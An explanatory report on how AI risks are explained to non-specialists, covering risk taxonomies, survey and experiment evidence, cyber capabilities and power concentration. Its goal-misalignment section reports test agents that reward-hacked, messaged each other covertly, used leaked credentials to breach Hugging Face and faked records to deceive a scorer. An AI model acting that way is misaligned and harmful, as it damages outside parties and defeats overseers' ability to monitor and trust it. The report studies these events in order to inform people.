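# How AI risks are explained to jurors, policymakers and other non-specialists

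## Who the audiences are and what counts as explaining a risk well

In May 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told nine jurors in an Oakland courtroom about the risks of AI. According to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), he listed risks including racial discrimination, job losses and emotional attachments that lead some chatbot users into psychosis. The jurors were there to hear Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, not to judge any of these risks.

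Explaining AI risk to non-specialists means telling people who neither build nor study AI what harm it could do, how that harm would come about and how sure anyone can be. Researchers name harms such as cyber misuse (using AI to break into, damage or defraud computer systems), goal misalignment (an AI system pursuing something other than what its developers or users intended) and concentration of power in a few hands that others can no longer restrain. Scientists, company executives, campaigners and lawyers explain these risks, mostly to people who cannot verify what they hear. Research on how to explain them well is at an early stage. Earlier work on communicating the risks and benefits of AI aimed mainly at technical readers and relied on long assessment reports, according to *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), a paper that proposes a card for both technical and non-technical readers.

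### Jurors, policymakers and the public

Jurors in American civil trials decide questions of fact using only the evidence the judge has admitted. The Ninth Circuit's *Preliminary Instructions*, part of a manual of model instructions for federal courts in California and other western states, describe the jurors' duty as applying the law to the facts they find. Jurors don't have to defer to an expert witness, someone the judge allows to give opinions because of specialist knowledge. The Ninth Circuit's *Opinion Evidence, Expert Witness*, a model instruction for criminal trials, allows jurors to accept or reject such an opinion and give it whatever weight they think it deserves.

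The questions a jury must answer can be very narrow. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", ABC News reported, and she kept talk of extinction and catastrophe out of Russell's testimony, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, and jurors did not need to understand the dangers of AI to decide that.

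Policymakers face a wider question because they choose among measures, such as a reporting duty, a licence, a ban or doing nothing. They also have little time, and a city councillor may get a single hearing on a subject that the witnesses have studied for years. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research written with guidance from over 100 experts. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The synthesis makes no policy recommendations, so legislators must decide for themselves which measures to take in light of the evidence.

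Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, partly meet that reader's needs. They sort research problems by policy area, open each area with what is at stake and explain technical terms in ordinary words, though they too insist that they have not written a policy document. Testimony to legislators can be less orderly. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reported that former insiders warned a New York City Council hearing in October 2026 about losing control of AI, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was. Councillors in that position still need to know what a proposed rule would change, even if nobody can quantify the danger.

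Members of the public don't have to decide anything about AI risks. Those who take an interest decide whether to care about a risk and whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or changing how they vote. Many also use the technology. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) cite a tracking poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. Most people cannot verify a medical answer, so Zhou and colleagues argue that the useful decision may be whether to ask a chatbot a given question at all. An explanation that helps someone make that choice may not help them decide how to vote.

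### A few terms, and how they vary

An **AI model** is a computer program that takes in data and produces an output such as a prediction, a picture or a paragraph. It learns most of its rules from examples instead of having programmers write them. A large language model, or LLM, has learned from large amounts of text. Developers add other parts to a model, such as a chat window and content filters, to make an AI system, which is what people use.

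An **AI agent** is an AI system that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A chatbot asked about flights will describe some, but an agent can go to the airline's website and book one. This matters for judging risk because an agent's mistake can take effect before a person has read any of its output.

**Artificial general intelligence**, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. This wording is a compromise, because definitions vary, even between two reports by Bengio and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report* defines AGI as covering all or almost all cognitive tasks and calls such a system hypothetical, while the *Singapore Consensus* requires only that it do most cognitive work as well as humans. Musk told the jury that AGI is when AI becomes "as smart as any human", and ABC News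 described it to readers as technology that surpasses humans at many tasks, which arguably fits products already on sale. Two witnesses who agree about every fact could therefore still give different dates for AGI.

**Alignment** causes a less obvious confusion. The *International AI Safety Report* treats it as a property, a system's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The *Singapore Consensus* treats it as the activity of making or changing AI so that it behaves as intended. "This model is well aligned" refers to the property and "alignment is unsolved" to the activity, so a lay listener who hears both may reasonably think the speaker has contradicted herself. It can also be unclear whose intentions count, since a developer, a user and the wider society can want different things. The *Singapore Consensus* glossary warns that different authors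 use non-equivalent definitions, so it helps for listeners to ask what the speaker means by the word.

### Understanding, agreeing and acting

A speaker who says that an audience "got it" may mean several things. *Comprehension* is being able to restate a risk, explain how it would come about and apply it to a new case. For example, someone who understands cyber misuse could hear about a new product that reads a company's email and work out how a thief might use it. *Persuasion* is a change in belief, concern or policy preference after hearing a message, whether or not the listener understood it. *Mobilisation* is willingness to act, or action taken. *Calibration* is the match between a person's confidence and the strength of the evidence, so a person can be poorly calibrated by being either too sure or not sure enough.

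Suppose a pharmacist called Ines goes to a talk on AI and human extinction. Before the talk, she would have put the chance of disaster at one in ten and called that a guess. Afterwards she says one in two, and she is sure of it. When her son asks how an AI would actually cause one, she says, "It gets cleverer than us," and has nothing to add. She means to write to her representative but never does.

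The talk persuaded Ines but did not mobilise her. Nor did she comprehend the argument, since she can restate its conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. Her calibration probably got worse, because she became more certain and can point to little that would justify it. An expert's word is some evidence, and people reasonably trust bridges they can't explain, but such trust works best where experts agree, and they disagree about extinction from AI. Conversely, a listener can understand an argument without being persuaded. An engineer who can set out the whole argument and thinks it mistaken has fully understood it, so the speaker has no reason to call the explanation a failure.

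Part of Ines's evening has a real counterpart. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people before and after a talk on the case that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Their estimates of the risk rose, as did their confidence in those estimates, which rose most among the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject before. We don't know whether anyone understood the argument better, because the survey had no question about that.

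In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people received structured information about the risks of using LLMs for health questions. The researchers had predicted that it would raise people's confidence, but it did not, whereas hearing about AI risks did make people more confident in Kestin and Soares's study. The two studies measured different kinds of confidence, in different audiences and about different dangers. Kestin and Soares asked how sure people were of a probability of catastrophe, while Zhou and colleagues asked how sure they were about when to use a chatbot. Many apparent disagreements in this field similarly arise because respondents were answering different questions. Neither study measured calibration, which would have required comparing people's confidence with the strength of the evidence or with how often they were right.

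Older work on health and safety also describes the gap between worry and action. Zhou and colleagues point to the Extended Parallel Process Model, a theory of how people respond to frightening messages, which separates how people judge a threat from whether they think something can be done about it. They also cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which fear-based messages generally worked, and worked better when they came with information on how to respond. Strong feeling alone may achieve less than a speaker hopes. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a randomised test on climate change, not AI, in which researchers showed American parents AI-written letters "from the future". It found clear limits on what the letters could achieve, even when emotional engagement rose.

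### What each kind of study can show

A survey records what a group of people say they believe at one moment. Researchers can extend the answers to a whole population if they have drawn the sample well, so the choice of respondents matters a lot. Several groups have answered the same question about whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares report agreement from 70% of 1,001 US voters in July 2023, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and 93% of the people who answered both surveys at their own event in 2026, before the talk began. Because both the people and the dates differ, it is unclear how much each contributes to the gap. People can also agree with the statement without any idea of how extinction would happen. A survey can test comprehension only if it includes questions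 with right and wrong answers, and most polls on AI ask for opinions.

Randomised experiments are better for establishing cause and effect. Because chance decides who gets which message, the groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, and researchers can attribute a later difference to the message. Zhou and colleagues randomly divided 500 US adults among five conditions. One group saw only the standard line "AI can make mistakes". The other four saw cards describing particular risks, either general or specific to health, with or without an explanation of how LLMs work. On a five-point scale, average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 with the standard line and 2.73 with the cards, a moderate drop. Average confidence in deciding when to rely on AI was 3.97 with the standard line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. The health-specific cards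 lowered trust more than the general ones did. Explaining how LLMs work had no clear additional effect.

The experiment measured trust and confidence immediately after people read the cards, and its participants were paid volunteers on an online platform. Its final questionnaire did not test whether they could explain the risks they had just read about. People who knew more about AI did seem to gain confidence from the cards, but their knowledge was measured with a two-question quiz. The finding also comes from a set of 15 exploratory tests, about one of which would be expected to look significant by chance alone.

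A before-and-after study asks the same people the same questions before and after an event. It suits talks and panels, where a control group is hard to arrange, and it shows how individual answers changed as well as the average. Of roughly 180 people at the Harvard event, Kestin and Soares could match 89 across both surveys. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band; 29 people raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the argument and how much from the setting. People had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to give a higher number afterwards. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and their views might have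 changed differently. Soares was also the speaker, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study but not a reason to discard its figures.

Unlike the other methods, case records such as transcripts, filings, press reports and outcomes show what people responsible for a real decision were told and what they then did. They are poor at showing why. According to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), the jury in Musk's case took about 90 minutes. Its verdict was advisory, though the judge adopted it. The jury found only that Musk had waited too long to sue, so the verdict doesn't show whether jurors understood Russell or believed him. Council hearings have the same weakness. If a bill passes after a hearing, the testimony may have changed votes, or the bill may already have had enough support. Records also tend to come from unusual disputes, and a quarrel between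 the founders of one AI company is weak evidence of how juries in general respond to warnings about AI.

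## The main AI risks and how each could cause harm

The harms that Russell listed for the Oakland jury have little in common except that they involve AI. Researchers have tried to sort such harms into categories, which matter to lay audiences because people writing briefings can easily leave out a danger that has no category.

### How researchers sort the risks

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 synthesis sorts risks into three categories by how the harm comes about. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, summarises them in plain terms. *Malicious use* means intentionally using AI to cause harm, including through crime, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. *Malfunctions* occur when a system fails or operates outside its intended limits, and range from simple unreliability to loss of human control. *Systemic risks* come from widespread use, even if nobody intends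 harm. Only effects on jobs and effects on human autonomy have their own headings in this last category.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed more systemic risks than the 2026 edition does. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of the 2025 edition, the list also included market concentration, the global divide in AI research, the environment, privacy and copyright. The 2025 edition also had a section on bias. The 2026 edition may still discuss subjects that no longer have their own heading, but a councillor who skims its contents page will find neither discrimination nor concentration of power.

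*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery et al., 2024) is a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whose first version gathered more than 700 risks from 43 earlier classifications. Slattery and colleagues sort each risk by whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after the system's release. They also sort the risks by subject into seven domains, including discrimination, misinformation and the ways people interact with computers. Because the entries depend on what earlier authors chose to write about, a domain with many entries has received attention, but its risks are not necessarily likely or severe.

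*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) presents an older scheme with four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. It is the only one of these schemes with separate categories for competition and careless organisations, which helps explain why sensible people might release something dangerous. It leaves out most everyday harms, such as those from a biased hiring tool, because they are not catastrophes in the paper's sense.

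The table shows where some familiar harms end up.

| Harm | Bengio and colleagues (2026) | MIT repository | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | No heading | Discrimination and toxicity | Outside its scope |
| Job loss | Systemic risks | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | AI race |
| Misinformation | Malicious use if deliberate, malfunction if not | Misinformation, or malicious actors if deliberate | Malicious use |
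| Biological misuse | Malicious use | Malicious actors | Malicious use |
| Harm to vulnerable users | No heading; closest is human autonomy | Human-computer interaction | Outside its scope |
| Concentration of power | No heading | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Malicious use |

Biological misuse is the easiest risk to classify because it requires someone who wants a weapon. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement in which an international group of experts warned that AI is lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology. Harm to vulnerable users is much harder to classify. When a lonely teenager comes to depend on a chatbot, there is no attacker, and the product may be working exactly as its makers designed it.

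Cyber misuse, goal misalignment and concentration of power need longer explanations than the other risks because each involves several steps between today's technology and serious harm, and people dispute some of those steps.

### Cyber misuse

People attack computer systems for money, for secrets, to disrupt an enemy and sometimes to show off. They usually have to find a weakness in a target's software or staff, use it to get in, and move from machine to machine until they reach something worth stealing or holding to ransom. Few people can do all of this, and a small firm with poor defences has often been safe because no skilled attacker would spend a week on it.

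AI could remove that protection by making skilled work cheap. Chatbots can write fluent scam messages in many languages. Newer models can also search code for flaws, build working attacks on them, and carry out a long series of steps without a person directing each one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well they can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, covers a model from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. Those exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first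 model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished in 6 of 10.

AISI also tracks the length of task a model can handle, measured by how long a human expert would take. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or roughly tripling each year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new rate of progress, partly because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six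 every time.

These tests are easier than real attacks in important ways. AISI placed the model inside the simulated network at the start, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access. But the tests understate what models can do in one respect, because AISI limited how much text a model could process per attempt and results were still improving at that limit.

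Sceptics accept most of these measurements but doubt that they imply a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, while people adapt. They argue that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. A mail filter, for instance, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Defenders can also use the same AI tools as attackers to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

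Some of the evidence supports them. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, separates finding a flaw from building an attack that uses it. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at building attacks, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May 2026, reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but companies had also begun spending far more on looking for them. When the model examined curl, a heavily checked piece of software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

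The reply is that defence must be not only possible but quick. A company can know about a flaw for months before every customer has installed the fix, and attackers can target any customer who hasn't. Epoch AI concluded that if such models became widely available, people would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. That may happen soon. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

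The growth in capability has been measured, at least under test conditions, and it is reasonable to infer from it a large rise in successful attacks. Whether attackers or defenders will gain more is still disputed, and the answer is probably different for a bank with a security team than for a village school.

### Goal misalignment

Suppose a call centre pays its staff for each call they close. Some will solve problems faster, but others will hang up on customers, because that also closes a call. The manager wanted satisfied customers but paid for closed calls, which are easier to count.

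AI developers face a similar problem. They train models partly through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training raises the score, but it advances the developer's real aim only as long as the two rise together. That has to hold for every behaviour the model can find, including those the developer never thought of. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its score without advancing the developer's aim. Weak models find few ways to do this, but more capable models find more.

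In July 2026, reward hacking led to a break-in at a real company. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an AI agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a secret string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI used the flags the models returned (S) to measure how skilled they were (V). Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, so an honest agent could only report failure on them.

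Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI finding out what happened next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents "believed" and "wanted". These words are shorthand for what the agents wrote while working through a task, and using them doesn't settle whether an AI has beliefs.

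OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Many of those with impossible tasks began looking for a way to cheat, and they discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything, but they expected a scorer to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained that way. OpenAI had no scorer checking for this, so the agents could have passed by handing in their flags. Instead, they tried to fool the scorer they expected. Some looked for clues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using login details that its users had accidentally exposed. About 700 agents joined the attack, which got into Hugging Face's internal systems on 11 July.

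Correction failed at several points. Training is the main tool for correcting a model, and here it had encouraged the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more often as one training run went on.

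People also missed chances to intervene. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed the routes it had found and restarted testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had a new way to exchange messages. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response.

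Checking a model's behaviour is also harder if the model can alter the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 records of the agents' work. All were small trials, and the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people. Still, the same trick might fool a person who relies on the same record. The investigators could not read everything, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

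The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. Wijk and colleagues' account fits the agents' written reasoning better, although OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove confidential material. In both accounts, the agents were pursuing a passing score instead of the skill it was meant to measure.

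Getting from this to human extinction takes several more inferences. Researchers who fear loss of control argue that an agent with almost any goal has reasons to gain access, gather resources and avoid interruption, because these help it succeed. A far more capable agent might do so for months, with control over money or infrastructure, and hide it well enough that nobody could reverse the result. The July agents gained access and tried to hide what they had done, but neither account contains evidence that they had plans beyond their tests.

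A sceptic can therefore see the incident as a serious but ordinary engineering failure. OpenAI calls it an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its customers' products have. In early experiments, restoring the standard instructions and software that surround its products made such break-ins more than 100 times less likely. Other incidents look like mistakes in setting up a test. Anthropic traced four of its own incidents to tests built by a single partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had accidentally connected the test to the internet.

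Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. In the meantime, they think familiar precautions, such as giving a system no more access than its job requires, would limit any damage.

The July incident somewhat weakens that argument, because the harm came from a test, before anyone had trusted the research model with anything. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but had joined in because they thought it would help the group. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The behaviour isn't confined to one company. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 incidents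 in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

The incident shows that a developer can train an agent to pursue the wrong thing and fail to notice for weeks, and that the agent can harm outsiders in the meantime. One of the July investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. How much worse such incidents could become depends on whether precautions improve as fast as the models do, which nobody has measured.

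### One incident in two categories

Under the definitions in the 2026 synthesis, the cyberattack that Hugging Face's engineers faced was a malfunction and arguably a small loss of control. It wasn't malicious use, because no person intended any harm. In the MIT repository, it would be classified as harm that an AI system caused on purpose, in pursuit of a goal, before the system's release. Hendrycks and colleagues could classify it under rogue AIs or, given the missed alarms, under organisational risks. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI itself considered it a failure of alignment as much as of security.

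The AISI evaluation that went wrong later the same month is just as hard to classify, because a test for one risk produced an example of another. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that acted against real people and organisations while the institute was testing whether criminals could misuse them. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the technical paper, which counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts, none successful. The paper reports uncertainty about how far the model recognised that its targets were real.

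Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a lawsuit by campaign groups against five AI developers, combines the two labels, alleging thousands of "autonomous cyberattacks and similar 'loss of control' events". Both labels can be accurate, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem is criminals, a legislator might restrict who can use a model, pay for better defences and prosecute offenders. Those measures would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, whose only user was OpenAI, but better training, stronger containment and closer monitoring might have.

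An incident in one category can also lead to harm in another. The July incident was a failure of alignment, but OpenAI expects attackers to copy the way the agents worked together and use it deliberately.

### Concentration of power

An AI system that does exactly what its owner asks could still be dangerous if it let the owner act without anyone else's consent. Assessing this risk takes more inference than assessing cyber misuse or misalignment, because nobody has yet used AI to take over a country.

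The argument usually begins with one company taking the lead. AI systems already help to write software and run experiments, so the company with the best system may be able to build the next one sooner. If each improvement speeds up the one after it, a lead of a few months could grow until rivals can't catch up. AISI's figures are somewhat reassuring, because the gap between open-weight and leading closed models on cyber tasks was six to ten months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed.

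But those figures compare only models that developers have released. The research model behind most of the July attack was never meant for the public, and even the outside investigators could not run it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure important software before attackers had anything similar. That was a sensible precaution, but it also let a private company decide who would first use an unusually powerful tool.

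With enough computing power, a company with a technological lead could run something like a workforce of AI agents. Once it has trained a model, the number of copies it can run depends mainly on how many chips and how much electricity it controls. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for its July tests. Outside scrutiny can also depend on computing power. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, which also gave them a tenfold increase in its limit on how much text they could process. OpenAI cooperated, and the investigators published findings that embarrassed it. But they had no power to compel cooperation, and they admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

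Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that anyone who seizes power has always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and that these people can and sometimes do refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group would no longer have to win them over. The group might be a head of state who deploys AI that is loyal to him alone, company insiders who build a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later buys, or people with sole access to the most capable models.

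The July incident bears on this argument because more than 90% of the 533 agents already on the message board when the attack began joined in, although agents had recognised that it was wrong. An order that most soldiers accept may still meet resistance because soldiers differ from one another, whereas copies of the same model may share the same weaknesses. The incident is only suggestive evidence, because breaking into a website to pass a test is very different from firing on a crowd, and developers can train models to refuse such orders.

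People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI did the work and AI companies paid the taxes, leaders would have less reason to keep citizens healthy, educated or content. People might still vote, but with less and less effect. Each step could look reasonable to those taking it, as when a ministry replaces clerks with faster, more accurate software.

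Almost every step in these accounts is open to doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption applies especially to armies and civil services, which buy technology slowly and under rules that others can contest. Several companies are close behind the leading ones, and a would-be dictator's opponents would have AI too. People also don't lose their rights as soon as they stop being useful to the economy. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many countries are very careful not to offend them.

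Defenders of the argument can answer that pensioners live in societies that still depend on working people, many of whom are their children. Some political scientists have found that governments funded by oil revenue, which rely less on their citizens' taxes, tend to be less accountable, though others dispute the pattern. Slow adoption is also less reassuring if governments come to see AI as a race, because an army that believes its enemy is about to automate may not wait for the usual procurement rules.

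Neither side can point to a decisive case. So far, people have observed private control over powerful models and over much of the access that outside investigators need. It is still a forecast that this control will grow until nobody can check it, and that forecast depends on AI becoming able to replace people in most kinds of work.

The dispute matters in practice because measures against one risk can make another worse. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that limiting powerful AI to a few trusted parties, which might reduce cyber misuse, would concentrate power. Davidson and colleagues want several independent parties to have access to the most capable systems, so that no one group can use them unopposed. But each additional party is another place from which a model could leak to criminals.

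## What non-specialists already believe and how understanding is tested

People who hear an explanation of AI risk already have some idea of what AI is and how it might go wrong. Psychologists call this a *mental model*. Someone who pictures AI as a calculator may take "the system pursued the wrong goal" to mean a typing error, while someone who pictures it as a mind may take it to mean a rebellion. Speakers can't tell which misunderstanding to correct unless they know which picture their audience holds.

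### The mental models method

In *Risk Communication* (2002), Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman describe how to design explanations around people's existing beliefs. Researchers first map how experts understand a risk, usually in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They then interview lay people, starting with a broad prompt such as "Tell me about radon" and following up only on what the person mentions, to avoid planting ideas. Twenty or thirty interviews usually bring out most of the common beliefs, and a questionnaire given to a larger sample shows how common each one is. The researchers compare the lay and expert accounts and write an explanation that addresses the gaps that would change someone's decision. They test it on new readers and revise it before releasing it.

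Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, shows why the comparison matters. Half of any radon decays in under four days, so the problem goes away once a householder stops more from building up. Some people believed instead that radon contaminates a house permanently, as long-lived radioactive waste would. They might know that it causes lung cancer and still see no point in testing for it, and more information about cancer would not help them.

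For goal misalignment, the diagram could show how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, from a flawed training score to the access the agents gained and the warnings people missed. Few experts would dispute these steps for today's systems. Experts disagree about whether a far more capable system could escape correction altogether, so the diagram should mark that step as disputed.

People need different parts of the diagram depending on what they have to decide. A hospital manager deciding whether to let an AI agent edit patient records needs to know about access and monitoring. A legislator considering a duty to report incidents needs to know that a developer can miss an incident for weeks, but neither of them needs to understand the mathematics of training.

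### What people think AI is

In the interview step, researchers ask lay people what they believe before explaining anything to them. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes close to answering that question for AI in general. The institute studies how people reason about social issues. It looks for assumptions that people apply without noticing, and it finds that one person can hold several conflicting ones.

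Two of these assumptions matter for goal misalignment. Many people treat technology as objective and basically helpful, so when AI causes harm they blame whoever was using it. Many also see AI as opposed to humankind and far more independent of people than it is. This second assumption allows for harm that is no user's fault, but it puts the blame on the machine.

People do not always look for a culprit, though. When Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) asked Americans why they thought AI unsafe, the main reasons they gave in their own words included inaccuracy as well as malicious users and a lack of regulation. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports similar views from a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 US adults, conducted in October 2025. Just 15% agreed that AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad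 way, and 49% disagreed. Almost three-quarters knew that an AI's definitive answer might still be wrong, but only about 40% said they knew what people mean when they say that AI is "hallucinating", the usual jargon for making things up. A speaker can therefore build on the widespread knowledge that chatbots make things up, and probably doesn't need the word "hallucinating".

People can know that an AI system makes mistakes without knowing that it can pursue the wrong goal. In the same survey, 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems, which produce text, images or music, "can only do what humans tell them to do", while a third disagreed. The statement is ambiguous. One person may agree because a chatbot waits for a question, and another because developers control what it learns. The survey had also told respondents that some AI works without human supervision, which may have made some of them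 less likely to agree. Yet 65% said that these systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. The two groups add up to more than 100%, so some respondents held both views.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested factual knowledge directly in a preregistered survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. One question asked whether large language models work by prediction, by following a predefined set of rules, or through a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. Respondents could earn a small payment for a correct answer, but only 24% chose prediction, the correct one.

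That is worse than guessing, which would have given about a third, so many people probably had a wrong picture of AI rather than none. The two wrong answers would lead to different mistakes about misalignment. Someone who thinks a model follows fixed rules may expect a programmer to find the faulty rule and delete it, while someone who thinks it copies the brain may expect it to have human motives, such as resentment or ambition. But the question is a crude test, because a person could pick "prediction" and still have no idea how training could go wrong.

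Respondents knew even less about industrial robots. About 12% could estimate the number per 1,000 workers in their country to within five, and most guessed too high.

### How worried people are

Battiston and colleagues' respondents had limited knowledge of AI, but two-thirds thought it would reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The researchers also asked people for their opinions in their own words and used a language model to sort the answers by outlook and certainty. It classed 54% of the pessimistic answers as highly certain, against 40% of the optimistic ones. This suggests that a speaker will often meet people with firm opinions based on little knowledge of the technology. It doesn't prove that the pessimists were badly calibrated, since economists also disagree about AI and jobs.

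Concern about AI is widespread, but many people rank other problems above it. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried about a child developing a romantic relationship with an AI. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. But respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People can be sincerely worried about something when a pollster brings it up and rarely think about it otherwise.

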